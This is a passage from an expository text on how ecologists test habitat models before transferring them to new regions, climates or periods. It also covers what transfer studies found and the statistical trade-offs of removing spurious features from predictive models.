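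The method can work only if the shortcut model becomes less confident when the shortcut is wrong. That is plausible for photographs, where the network's input also includes the bird, and a mismatch between bird and background can lower its confidence. The method fails in the two-cue example if one model uses only the spurious cue and the other only the stable one. After calibration on the pooled training data, the first model would have a confidence of 82.5% in every case and the second 75%. Selection would therefore always choose the first model, even in the environment where the spurious cue is right only 10% of the time.

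## How ecologists check a habitat model before transferring it

Ecologists often want predictions for a valley nobody has surveyed or for a future climate. They use the word "transfer" for applying a model to a place, period or population other than the one its training data came from. They can't test the model's predictions there, but they usually know its inputs from satellites, weather stations or climate projections, and several of their checks need only those inputs.

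### From field records to a map

A species distribution model estimates where a species can live. Ecologists combine records of sites where the species has been found with either sites where surveyors looked for it and didn't find it or a random "background" sample of the region. They then record environmental predictors, such as temperature and rainfall, for each site. A statistical or machine-learning method fits a relation between these predictors and the species' presence, and ecologists apply that relation to every cell of a grid to produce a map. In *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010) modelled the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since 1935, using 1,183 presence records, 451 absence records and eight climate variables.

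Habitat models depend heavily on proxies, because few people have mapped what animals and plants respond to. Kestrels hunt voles, but an ecologist who has no vole counts may use vegetation height instead. A proximal predictor, such as the vole supply, acts directly on the organism. A distal predictor, such as vegetation height, is further back in the causal chain or merely correlated with something proximal. The distinction is a matter of degree. Mean annual temperature is more proximal than elevation, but more distal than the frost that kills a seedling.

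In *A practical overview of transferability in species distribution modelling*, Werkowska, Márquez and colleagues (2016) write that most physical predictors in use explain animal distributions only indirectly. They warn that models with only indirect predictors are particularly error-prone outside their training area, because the correlations between these predictors and the resources a species needs vary in space and time.

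### Elevation and temperature

A hypothetical mountain plant lives wherever the mean annual temperature is between 3 and 9 °C. Where ecologists collect their data, the temperature is 15 °C at sea level and falls by 6 °C for every 1,000 m of elevation. The plant therefore grows there between 1,000 and 2,000 m, and a model that uses elevation fits the data as well as one that uses temperature.

| | Temperature at sea level | Where the plant can live | Elevation model | Temperature model |
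|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mountains | 15 °C | 1,000–2,000 m | 1,000–2,000 m | 1,000–2,000 m |
| Same mountains, 3 °C warmer | 18 °C | 1,500–2,500 m | 1,000–2,000 m | 1,500–2,500 m |
| Mountains farther north | 9 °C | 0–1,000 m | 1,000–2,000 m | 0–1,000 m |

After the warming, half of the band that the elevation model predicts is too hot for the plant, and the model misses the new habitat above 2,000 m. In the northern mountains, nearly everything it predicts is too cold. The selection diagram is the one described earlier, with latitude as a second reason for the selection node:

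$$\text{elevation} \rightarrow \text{temperature} \rightarrow \text{presence}, \qquad S \rightarrow \text{temperature}$$

A model that uses only elevation therefore fails the path test. Ecologists usually choose a proxy like elevation knowingly, so it isn't necessarily a spurious feature. But it fails in the same way as one when its link to the proximal variable changes.

Ecologists may still need to keep the distal predictor in some cases. If the stronger ultraviolet light at high elevations also harmed the plant, the diagram would need a second arrow, from elevation to presence. Temperature would then be a collider, and a model would pass the check only if it included both predictors.

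### Values outside the training range

The first thing to check is whether any predictor takes values that the training data never reached. Elith and colleagues introduced multivariate environmental similarity surfaces (MESS) for this purpose. For each predictor, let $p$ be its value at the new site and $f$ the percentage of training sites with a lower value. The formula below follows the code of an R function, *Calculate Multivariate Environmental Similarity*:

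$$\text{similarity} = \begin{cases} 100\,(p - \min)/(\max - \min) & \text{if } f = 0 \\ 2f & \text{if } 0 < f \le 50 \\ 2(100 - f) & \text{if } 50 < f < 100 \\ 100\,(\max - p)/(\max - \min) & \text{if } f = 100 \end{cases}$$

Here $\min$ and $\max$ are the lowest and highest training values. The MESS score of a site is its lowest similarity across all predictors. A score near 100 means every predictor is close to its median in the training data. A negative score means at least one predictor is outside its training range.

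Take five invented training sites:

| Training site | Mean temperature | Annual rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 °C | 1,300 mm |
| B | 6 °C | 1,400 mm |
| C | 8 °C | 900 mm |
| D | 10 °C | 800 mm |
| E | 13 °C | 600 mm |

The ecologist wants predictions for three new sites: P (7 °C, 1,100 mm), Q (11 °C, 1,200 mm) and R (15 °C, 500 mm). Site R is 2 °C hotter than any training site, and the training temperatures span 10 °C, so its similarity for temperature is −20. Its similarity for rainfall is −12.5. R's score is the lower of the two, −20. P scores 80 and Q scores 40.

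The GRASS module *r.mess* can also map which predictor is most dissimilar in each cell and how many predictors are out of range, so the ecologist knows which part of the fitted relation to examine.

A negative score matters because modelling methods handle unfamiliar values differently. *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models* (Qiao, Feng and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three strategies. Truncation treats everything outside the training range as unsuitable. Clamping gives site R the prediction for the hottest conditions in the training data, and true extrapolation continues the fitted trend. The choice can determine whether the map shows the species at R, and ecologists can't tell from the training data which strategy is right.

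### New combinations of familiar values

Site Q has an unremarkable MESS score, but it is both warm and wet, while the warm sites in the training data are dry. *Predicting to new environments* (Zurell, Elith and Schröder, 2012) shows how a missing combination like this can cause prediction errors. The researchers simulated a species that did best at moderate temperatures and in dense woodland. Their samples covered the full range of temperature and of woodland cover, but not every combination of the two. One method, which fits smooth curves, continued its trend into the gap. Another, which adds up many small decision trees, held the last known value constant and predicted wrongly where woodland was dense. The usual plots, which vary one predictor and keep the others at their averages, did not make this obvious.

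Zurell and colleagues propose dividing each predictor's range into bins, five by default, and marking as novel any combination of bins that contains no training site. A single bin per predictor gives the same boundary as MESS. They tried the check on models of the black grouse in Switzerland. Two methods produced similar maps for 2001 and very different ones for 2100, and the main differences were in areas the check marked as novel.

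This approach works poorly for small surveys because they leave most combinations of bins empty. The grouse models had six predictors, so dividing each into five bins makes 15,625 possible combinations. Even P would count as novel, because none of the five training sites above falls in the same fifth of the rainfall range as P.

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, offer a tool called ExDet that does without bins. It uses two measures. The first, NT1, adds up how far each predictor lies outside its range:

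$$\text{NT1} = \sum_j \frac{\min(0,\; p_j - \min_j,\; \max_j - p_j)}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

For R this gives $-0.2 - 0.125 = -0.325$. MESS would count only the worse of the two predictors, as noted in the documentation for *r.exdet*, a GRASS version of the tool updated in March 2026.

The second measure, NT2, applies when every predictor is in range. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the average training site that allows for how much each predictor varies and how the predictors correlate:

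$$D^2(p) = (p - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (p - \mu), \qquad \text{NT2} = \frac{D^2(p)}{\max_i D^2(x_i)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of predictor averages over the training sites $x_i$, and $\Sigma$ is the predictors' covariance matrix over the same sites. An NT2 above 1 means the site is further from the average, by this measure, than any training site. Temperature and rainfall have a correlation of −0.91 in the training data, and Q goes against that pattern. Its squared distance is 10.5, while the largest among the training sites is 3.1, so its NT2 is 3.4. The tool can also identify the predictor whose removal would reduce the distance most.

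Because this distance is measured from the average, it can miss a gap in the middle of the data. If half of the training sites were in cold, wet mountains and half on hot, dry plains, a site with a climate halfway between the two would get a distance of zero, although no training site resembled it.

### The area of applicability

A check that looks for the nearest training site would find that gap. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, use one to define a model's area of applicability, the area where its error in cross-validation should hold on average. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after fitting it to the others. Their method has five steps:

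1. Standardize each predictor, so that its standard deviation in the training data is 1.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the fitted model.
3. Find the distance $d_k$ from the new site $k$ to the nearest training site, and divide it by the average distance $\bar d$ between pairs of training sites. The result is the dissimilarity index, $DI_k = d_k / \bar d$.
4. Calculate the same index for every training site, counting only neighbours in other folds.
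5. Discard outliers among these values, and use the largest one left as the threshold. An outlier exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

In the example, both predictors have an importance of 1 and each training site is its own fold. The average distance between training sites is 1.81. The nearest training site to Q is C, which is 1.18 away, so Q has an index of 0.65. The training sites' own index values range from 0.33 to 0.54 with no outliers, so the threshold is 0.54.

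| New site | MESS | ExDet | Dissimilarity index | In the area of applicability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (7 °C, 1,100 mm) | 80 | 0.03 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Q (11 °C, 1,200 mm) | 40 | 3.4 | 0.65 | No |
| R (15 °C, 500 mm) | −20 | −0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |

Site R is out of range on both predictors, but it is inside the area of applicability because it is no further from site E than some training sites are from their nearest neighbours. An ecologist worried about how the model extrapolates should still look at R.

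Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks across Europe, each with 25 to 100 training sites. The true error was on average similar to the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability, but considerably larger outside it. In one task with 50 sites and a response between 0 and 1, the root mean square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

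These simulations used the same relation between climate and response for all of Europe. They show that the index can find places that lack training data, but they don't test whether it can find places where the relation is different.

A large index also doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, as Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge, since the fitted relation may happen to hold in new conditions. The result can depend on details that don't affect the model. According to the preprint of *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020), replacing a predictor with its logarithm would leave the predictions of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) unchanged but strongly affect the area of applicability.

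The index considers only the nearest training site, so a single unusual site can bring a whole region inside the area. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the training sites within the threshold distance. In the example, the count is 2 for P, 1 for R and 0 for Q. The researchers ran two simulations in which they predicted the true errors from curves fitted to cross-validation errors. The curve based on the count explained 74% of the variation in true error when the sites were randomly placed and 71% when they were clustered, compared with 57% and 40% for the dissimilarity index. On a real map of plant diversity in South America, parts of the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training sites. A free R package calculates both measures, and *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial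 prediction models* (2024) explains how to use it.

Both measures take their weights from the model, so they share its errors about which predictors matter. If the model in the example gave rainfall no weight, Q's index would fall to 0.21, well below the new threshold of 0.63, even if the species needed dry conditions. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that spurious predictors affect their count, and argue that dense training data are then even more important. Dense data help only if the spurious link persists. For the elevation model, a northern slope at 1,500 m would have many similar training sites, but the model would still wrongly predict the plant there.

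MESS and ExDet would miss this failure too if the ecologist ran them only on the model's inputs. Ecologists can catch it by including the proximal variable in the check, even when the model doesn't use it. Suppose a site at 1,500 m has a temperature of 6 °C in the training mountains and 0 °C in the northern ones. If the training sites reach 2,500 m, both 1,500 m and 0 °C are within the training range, but ExDet would flag the combination.

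### Predictors whose correlation changes

When two predictors are closely correlated, a model can fit the training data well while attributing the effect of one to the other. In the five-site example, each extra degree goes with about 81 mm less rain. If the species responds only to rainfall, a model that uses temperature instead will make predictions for Q as if it got about 760 mm of rain, when it gets 1,200 mm.

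Elith and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem. Several indirect predictors may together represent an unmeasured variable reasonably well, but if the correlations between them change in a new area, the predictions get worse. They add that MESS can't identify such changes. Climate variables are particularly prone to these changes. In Australia, for example, "temperature of the driest quarter" is a winter temperature in the north and a summer temperature in the south.

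Werkowska and colleagues recommend two checks. The first, done before fitting, is to calculate each predictor's variance inflation factor, $1/(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. A high value means that the model may have confused the predictor with another. In the example, the factor is 5.8 for both predictors, so the variance of each estimated effect in a linear model is 5.8 times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. The second check, done before transfer, is to compare the correlations among the predictors in the training area with those in the new area, for example with a Mantel test, which measures how closely two matrices agree. If the correlations differ, the confusion is likely to matter.

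They also suggest removing the predictors whose values differ most between the two areas, to make the model more transferable. This advice can lead an ecologist to remove the wrong predictor. In the mountain example, climate warming moves temperatures out of their training range but leaves elevations unchanged, so the ecologist would remove temperature and keep elevation.

### Holding out regions, periods and environments

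Cross-validation with random folds tests a model on sites close to its training sites. Neighbouring sites tend to have similar conditions, so the training and test sets share information and the score is too optimistic. Roberts and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017, according to R-universe's *Area of Applicability and Extrapolation Detection*, a software guide. Blocked validation instead holds out a whole region, period or type of environment.

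Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training sites in 50 tight clusters. The estimated error was 0.019 with random folds and 0.036 when they held out entire clusters. Each estimate was roughly right for its own area of applicability, but the area for the random folds was much smaller, covering little beyond the surroundings of the clusters. A low error from random folds therefore applies only to places very similar to the training sites.

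Each kind of block can reveal a different failure:

- **Regions.** If the training data come from both the southern and the northern mountains, an elevation model fitted in the south will fail in the north. Random folds within the southern mountains would give it an excellent score.
- **Periods.** Fitting the model to old records and testing it on recent ones can reveal links that change with the climate, such as the one between elevation and temperature.
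- **Environments.** Holding out the hottest or wettest sites shows how quickly errors grow as conditions become less familiar. Meyer and Pebesma vary the size of such blocks to relate the expected error to the dissimilarity index, so that users can choose how much error to accept. The training data limit how far this relation can extend.

The blocks should make the test about as hard as the intended use. Schumacher and colleagues chose folds so that the distances between test and training sites resembled those between the map's cells and the training sites. When the sites were placed randomly, this amounted to using ordinary random folds, so blocking isn't always the right choice.

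Like the invariance tests described earlier, blocked validation can reveal only changes that occur among the blocks. If all the training mountains are at the same latitude, the elevation model passes without being tested at any other latitude.

In the cane toad study, random cross-validation was little help in choosing a model for a new climate. Elith and colleagues compared 24 versions of their models with a physiological model, which uses temperature and how long ponds last to calculate where toads can move and breed. The versions that did better in cross-validation matched the physiological model's predictions for a much warmer Australia slightly less well, on average. The version with the lowest cross-validated AUC, 0.79, matched them best. The physiological model's results are only predictions, though, and the AUCs aren't fully comparable because the versions used different background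 data.

### A changed relation in familiar conditions

None of the novelty measures uses data on where the species lives in the new area, so they can't detect a change in how the species responds to conditions that the training data cover well.

If a competing plant in the northern mountains crowds out the first one wherever it is warmer than 6 °C, the first plant grows only between 500 and 1,000 m, but the temperature model still predicts it from sea level up to 1,000 m. The training data cover every temperature in that range, so a check for unfamiliar temperatures would not flag these sites. The model leaves out the path $S \rightarrow \text{competitor} \rightarrow \text{presence}$ in the selection diagram. Recording the competitor and using it as a predictor would close this path if the training data include sites with and without the competitor.

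Other causes are harder to record. The plant's seeds may never have reached the northern mountains, leaving suitable slopes empty. Or the northern populations may have adapted to the cold and grow at 1 °C, where the model predicts none. In both cases the selection node points directly to presence, so temperature and rainfall can't block it. Zurell and colleagues note that invasive species can occupy different conditions in their native and invaded ranges.

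Werkowska and colleagues therefore also require, for transfer, that the species be at equilibrium with its environment, meaning that it occurs in all climatically suitable areas and in no unsuitable ones. A rough measure of this is the species' actual range size divided by its potential range size. But the potential range usually has to come from a model, which may have the same fault. Even apparent equilibrium isn't enough. They cite a model of the spotted hyena whose predictions for the last interglacial period made no sense, because the animal's present range doesn't include all the conditions it can tolerate.

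The cane toad was still spreading, so it was not at equilibrium, and the records were incomplete. They included no toads from the far north of the Northern Territory, probably because surveyors had not covered this remote area. Local knowledge suggested that toads lived there. The background samples did include the area, so the models treated its hot, humid conditions as available to toads. Two flexible methods therefore estimated that great heat was unsuitable for toads, and predicted that much of the north would become unsuitable as the climate warmed. A novelty check against those background samples would have classed the north's present climate as familiar.

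Elith and colleagues found the error by comparing the maps with the physiological model and looking at the fitted response to temperature. Forcing the two methods to fit smoother curves removed the decline at high temperatures. Comparison with a physiological model works best for species like the toad, whose range seems to depend mainly on climate. It would not have revealed the competitor in the northern mountains.

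## What tests of transferred habitat models found

Ecologists have tested transferred habitat models on hundreds of species, using either a region left out of the training data or records made later than the training data. Most of the models lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. The size of the drop does not show why accuracy fell. The new sites may have had conditions that the training data lacked, the species may have responded differently to familiar conditions, or the model may have relied on a proxy whose link with the species did not hold there. The novelty measures in the previous section can detect only the first of these causes.

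### Trees and birds in new regions

In *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space*, Charney, Record and colleagues (2021) used US Forest Service records of 108 tree species in the western United States. For each species, they divided the map into quarters at the median latitude and longitude of its records. They fitted 11 kinds of model to one quarter, using only climate variables, and predicted the tree's presence in the opposite quarter.

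Within the training quarter, every kind of model had an average AUC above 0.7. In the opposite quarter, the share of transfers that beat guessing ranged from 79% for a simple regression method to 46% for a method that marks a site as suitable if its climate falls within the range of the records. For many of the common methods, about 30% of transfers were worse than random (an AUC below 0.5). That share would have been about half if the models had learned nothing that transferred, so they did carry some information. But a conservation manager needs a map for one species, and Charney and colleagues warn that for about one species in three, reserves drawn from these maps would probably capture fewer trees than reserves placed at random.

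Climatic novelty seems to explain much of the drop in accuracy. Both measures of accuracy fell with climatic distance from the training data, but only one fell with geographic distance. Checking the climate data would therefore have given some warning. The test was also hard, as the paper acknowledges, because splitting a tree's range through the middle can leave only one side of its climatic tolerance in the training data.

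An invented species shows how much damage this can do. Its abundance is 10 at 8 °C and falls by 2 for every degree warmer or colder. In a northern region with temperatures from 4 to 8 °C, abundance rises with temperature. A model that continues this trend into a southern region with temperatures from 8 to 12 °C predicts an abundance of 18 at the hottest site, where the true abundance is 2. It ranks the southern sites in reverse order, although the species follows the same rule everywhere. An ecologist who modelled each region separately would find opposite trends and might conclude that the relation had changed. A novelty check would flag the southern sites but would not reveal that the predicted trend there was reversed.

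Tests on North American breeding birds were ambiguous in the same way. Ecologists divided the ranges of 129 species into hexagons of about 106,000 square kilometres. In each hexagon they fitted a model that predicted abundance from climate and satellite data, then applied it to the others. For the 109 species whose models worked acceptably in their own hexagons, the correlation between predicted and observed abundance was on average 43% lower elsewhere. Transfers tended to be worse for species that have large ranges, live short lives or inhabit flat terrain. The terrain effect suggests that models transferred poorly because they met new conditions, since a single mountainous hexagon contains many of the conditions found elsewhere. The effect of short lives may instead reflect a change in how abundance relates to the environment, since species with short generations can adapt to local conditions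 faster.

For 54% of the 96 species in a further analysis, accuracy fell as the hexagons overlapped less in some climate or vegetation variable. An ecologist could have measured that overlap beforehand. The amount of vegetation mattered for more species than any other variable. For 28% of the species, geographic distance was among the best explanations, perhaps because distant populations behave differently. A check of the model's inputs would not detect a difference in behavior.

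### Simulated species with a fixed relation

When researchers simulate a species, they know how climate determines where it can live and can hold that relation fixed. Qiao and colleagues simulated 16 species in the real climates of Eurasia and gave the models the same three climate variables that defined where each species could live. Errors therefore could not come from a changed relation or a poor choice of predictors. All 11 methods did well in conditions similar to the training data, worse in new combinations of values within the training range, and worst outside that range.

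Methods that treat unfamiliar conditions as unsuitable missed most of the suitable sites in those conditions. Maxent, one of the most widely used methods, found most of them but also marked many unsuitable sites as suitable. It was among the better methods when trained on one of six regions of Eurasia, but among the worst when trained on five. The best method therefore depends on how much of a species' tolerance the records cover, which nobody knows for a real species.

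In *Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*, Allyn, Brodie and colleagues simulated mobile marine animals off the west and northeast coasts of the United States. They fitted models to data from 1985 to 2004 and predicted distributions for 2005 to 2020, as the water warmed. Accuracy generally fell as conditions became more novel, but it sometimes rose when the new temperatures were close to the animal's optimum. This could happen with the invented species above, since a model trained between 4 and 6 °C would learn that warmer is better and would still be right at 7 and 8 °C. The error depends on where a site falls on the species' response curve, and a novelty score measures only how far the site is from the training data.

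### Invasive species

Ecologists can use introduced animals as a natural experiment by fitting a model to a species' native range and testing it where people have released the species. In *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals*, Biancolini, Broennimann and colleagues (2026) did this for nearly 200 mammal species, making 337 comparisons because some species had been introduced to several parts of the world. The median AUC was 0.949 in the native ranges and 0.660 in the new ones.

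Values outside the training range cannot explain this drop, because the team excluded climates with values beyond those in the native region before scoring the transfers. New combinations of values were also rare. ExDet, a tool that detects both kinds of novelty, classed more than 5% of the new region as novel in only 19 of the 337 comparisons. A novelty check would therefore have classed most of these transfers as safe. Part of the drop may come from the native score, which the team measured on randomly held-out records after discarding model runs that scored below 0.7.

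Most of the errors were false alarms, in which a model marked a place as suitable although the animals don't live there. In the median case, the models marked as suitable 98% of the places where the animals now live, but correctly rejected only 63% of the places where they don't. Some false alarms may be suitable places that the animals haven't reached yet. In 89% of comparisons, the animals were absent from at least a tenth of the climates that they occupy at home and that also exist in the new region. If a squirrel hasn't yet reached a suitable forest, the test counts the model's prediction as an error, although a government that wants to know where the squirrel could spread would find the prediction useful. The statistical support for this explanation is weak, since empty climates went with only marginally more false alarms and had no significant effect on AUC.

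A changed relation between climate and where the animals lived had a clearer effect. In 23% of comparisons, at least a tenth of the climates the animals occupied in the new region had been available but unused at home. The larger this share, the lower the model's AUC and the more animals it missed.

A habitat model can fail almost completely when transferred between populations of the same species. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* reports that a model fitted to North American whitebrush missed 84% of the South American records, and one fitted to South American whitebrush missed 96% of the North American records. The paper concludes that the two populations have diverged in the climates they occupy. Some of the difference could also come from climates found on only one continent, which a novelty check would detect.

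Ecologists can get some warning that a relation has changed in a new region by testing models of species already established there. *Forecasting alien species establishment and source regions* examined which ants might invade Japan. There were no Japanese records for testing models of ants that had never arrived, so the study first tested models of ants already established in Japan. It then identified properties of the training data and validation scores that were associated with successful transfers, and used them to decide which of the other forecasts to trust. This works only if the new arrivals resemble the earlier ones.

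### Tests against later records

Regos, Gagne and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of species traits and environmental predictors on performance and transferability*, fitted models of 27 bird species to counts made in 2000 in a mountain park in northwest Spain. The average AUC was 0.923 on randomly held-out counts from that year. In 2010 it was 0.615 at revisited points and 0.601 at a separate set. Fewer than a quarter of the species had an AUC above 0.7 in 2010.

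After ten years, testing at different points made little difference. Rainfall differed greatly between the two years, so a novelty check would probably have flagged a problem. Fires and farmland abandonment had also changed the landscape and its bird community. Random splits tend to overstate a model's performance, so some of the gap may already have existed in 2000. The design does not separate these causes.

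*Days of Future Passed* (Estrada-Peña, 2026) tests models over a longer period, using 65,868 dated records of four tick species from 1961 to 2025. Each model was fitted to one or more decades and then used to predict later ones. The main score was the Boyce index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the species turns up more often in places the model rates as more suitable. Models fitted to one or a few decades did well on their training data but often scored poorly on later decades. Those fitted to several decades transferred best, despite doing worse in training.

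Estrada-Peña concludes that early records covered too few of the climates in which ticks live, citing the finding that transferred maps had a higher Boyce index the more closely they resembled a map fitted to the later decade's own records. Some correlation is expected anyway, because the later records determine both the comparison map and the score. A forecaster also could not have calculated the resemblance in advance, because the later records did not exist yet. The improvement from training on more decades is better evidence, but it could reflect either ticks spreading or people looking for them in more places. Depending on the species, between 37% and 67% of the records date from 2020 or later.

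Training on older data can also be an advantage. *Improving the temporal transferability of species distribution models under climate change*, by Chen and Li, modelled white oak across the eastern United States in the 1900s and today. The model fitted to the 1900s transferred better to the present than the present-day model did to the past. Chen and Li suggest that climate novelty and a change in the factors that limit the tree may explain the difference. A transfer can be safe in only one direction, because one period may include most of the other's conditions but not vice versa.

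### How much the predictors mattered

Regos and colleagues also compared three kinds of predictor: climate, land cover, and satellite measures of how vegetation grows through the year. Models using only one kind had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89 on held-out counts from 2000. Combining the three raised accuracy in both years, but the 2010 predictions remained poor. Adding climate models fitted to the whole Iberian Peninsula, which cover a wider range of conditions, improved the predictions for 2000 but made no clear difference to those for 2010.

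*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) trained models to predict how many species of fungi live on tree roots. It trained them on one continent, Europe or Asia, and tested them on the other. The transfer failed in both directions with every set of predictors. The paper attributes this to regional history, since the fungi present in a region depend on its host trees and on barriers to their spread. In a selection diagram, this history would be a path from the selection node to the label that the models' inputs do not block.

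Testing a model only within the surveyed area can hide a poor choice of predictors. *OCELOT* (2026), which presents a model of 100,000 species, discusses an earlier finding that environmental variables barely improve predictions made from a site's coordinates. The test sites in that earlier work lay between the training sites. Coordinates can stand in for climate, soil and history there, because neighbouring sites tend to share them. On an unsurveyed continent, the model has no training data linking coordinates to these conditions.

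None of these studies compared a proxy directly with the variable it stands in for, on the same transfer. They show that transfers often fail, but not how often a proxy caused the failure.

### What ecologists have settled since 2018

*Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models* (Yates, Bouchet and colleagues, 2018) lists twelve open problems identified by fifty experts. The experts illustrated the state of the field with 20 published transfers, of which nine succeeded, six had mixed results and five failed. These numbers are not a success rate, because the experts chose the examples to show variety.

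The experts thought that differences in environment matter more than distance in kilometres. The results for tree species support this, though distance was still a useful predictor of failure for some birds. The experts also doubted that any one algorithm would be best everywhere, and later studies have not found one. For example, boosted regression trees did better than Maxent on ticks, but the 11 methods tested on tree species did not differ significantly in how well they handled geographic distance.

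The evidence is less consistent about which species' models transfer well. Yates and colleagues cited studies in which models of wide-ranging species transferred less well, and the North American birds fit that pattern. In the Spanish park, models of habitat specialists did better than models of generalists in 2000 but not in 2010. The species with the best validation scores therefore may not have the most reliable forecasts.

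Nobody knew in 2018 how similar two environments must be for a transfer to work, and there is still no general threshold. One rule of thumb was to extend a predictor's sampled range by no more than a tenth of its width. For training sites between 3 and 13 °C, that would allow predictions up to 14 °C. The area of applicability provides a more careful limit, but the model's cross-validation error may be too high even inside it. In the marine simulations, accuracy began to fall before the new conditions were distinguishable from the old ones, which is also evidence against a sharp threshold.

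The experts' highest priority was to agree on how to measure transferability, but there is no agreement yet. The tests described here use AUC, the Boyce index and correlations, so nobody can rank their results on one scale. In *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, Matsui (2026) tests ways of validating models of three invasive plants across continents and still calls the question a major knowledge gap. There is much stronger evidence that a good score on randomly held-out data does not guarantee a good transfer.

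### How far this applies to other predictive models

The same pattern appears in other environmental models. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026) is a benchmark for models that predict exchanges between ecosystems and the air, such as the water that evaporates from a forest. The best baseline had a median error of 3.9 in new time periods, 4.7 at randomly chosen new sites and 5.6 at new sites chosen to require extrapolation in temperature. Testing only on new periods would have underestimated the error at the hardest sites. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) found that even blocked validation designed to match the prediction area underestimated the error when much of that area had unfamiliar conditions.

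The chest X-ray networks described earlier also lost accuracy at new hospitals, and again, testing on a random split of the original images gave little warning. But the fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.60 for birds doesn't indicate how much accuracy an X-ray network would lose at a new hospital, because the AUC of a habitat model depends on how much plainly unsuitable land the test includes. For example, adding a desert to the test area for a mountain plant would raise the AUC without improving the model.

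Novelty is also harder to measure in images than in habitat data. A habitat model usually has a short list of named predictors, so an ecologist can see that rainfall is out of range and ask what the species would do. In an X-ray, a new watermark changes only a small fraction of the pixels. A developer could measure novelty in the network's internal features, but that measure would reflect the network's errors about what matters, just as the area of applicability reflects a habitat model's errors.

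Ecologists often see habitat models lose accuracy gradually as climates become less similar, but this pattern is a poor guide to how a model that relies on a hospital's watermark will fail. Many ecological proxies depend on physical processes, such as the cooling of air with elevation, whereas a hospital can change its watermark overnight.

Habitat labels also differ from medical ones. A valley with no squirrels may be suitable habitat that they haven't reached yet. Diagnoses can be wrong too, but not for this reason.

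Hospitals can often check a prediction within days or weeks, but no one can yet check a prediction about forests in 2080. A developer who can get even a modest number of labelled cases from the new setting can test directly whether the relation between the spurious feature and the outcome has changed.

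## What removing a spurious feature gains and costs

When labelled cases from a new setting show that a spurious feature's link with the label has weakened, the developer can delete the feature from the inputs and refit the model, or alter the training data so that the model learns to ignore it. Either method can reduce errors where the link has failed. But removing the feature can also make predictions worse, and the other inputs may still carry the same information.

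### The error that an uninformative feature adds

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give an exact figure for the gain under one assumption. Let $c$ be the core features, $s$ the spurious feature and $h(c, s)$ the model's prediction. Assume that in deployment, $s$ tells nothing more about the label $y$ to someone who already knows $c$. Let $\bar h(c)$ be the model's average prediction over all deployment cases with the same core features. Then

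$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h - y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar h - y)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(h - \bar h)^2\right]$$

This follows from writing the error $h - y$ as $(h - \bar h) + (\bar h - y)$, squaring it and averaging. The squares of the two parts give the two terms on the right, and the remaining term, twice the average of their product, is zero. Among cases with the same core features, the first part varies only with $s$ and the second only with $y$, and the assumption makes $s$ and $y$ independent. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, which is zero because the first part averages zero by construction.

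The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes in the predictions. Averaging the feature out lowers the squared error by exactly this amount.

Suppose half of the patients with a certain degree of lung opacity have the disease, and half of their X-rays carry a watermark. The model predicts a 70% chance of disease with the watermark and 30% without. If the watermark is uninformative, the average squared error is 0.29. Predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is 0.2 squared, because the watermark moves each prediction 20 percentage points away from 50%.

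### When the feature still carries information

If the feature still helps to predict the label, the product no longer averages zero and the equation gains a term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h - y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar h - y)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(h - \bar h)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(h, y \mid c)\right]$$

When the feature moves the prediction and the label in the same direction, the covariance is positive, and averaging the feature out helps only if the variance it causes in the predictions exceeds twice this covariance. In the example, the model predicts a disease rate 40 percentage points higher among patients with the watermark. If the true gap is 20 points, averaging the watermark out leaves the squared error unchanged. If the true gap is larger, averaging it out makes the predictions worse.

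Tanaka and colleagues tested a model whose inputs mixed both kinds of information. The model uses 59 features that summarize a numerical problem to estimate how likely one optimization algorithm is to beat another on it. The team stretched the scale on which the test problems score solutions, without changing how the solutions rank. Both algorithms consider only this ranking, so their behaviour stayed exactly the same, but 23 of the features changed. The table shows $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

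| Features the model uses | Original problems | Stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching leaves unchanged | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All, recalculated from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Original and recalculated versions together | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Deleting the 23 features improved performance by 0.22 on the stretched problems but lowered it by 0.40 on the original ones. Recalculating the features from ranks kept the part of their information that the algorithms use, and performed better than deletion on both sets. Adding the recalculated features without removing the originals barely helped, because the model still relied on the originals.

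The test problems came from the same 24 families as the training problems. On families absent from training, Tanaka and colleagues found that neither the recalculated features nor training on stretched problems brought $R^2$ above zero.

### Refitting changes more than one feature

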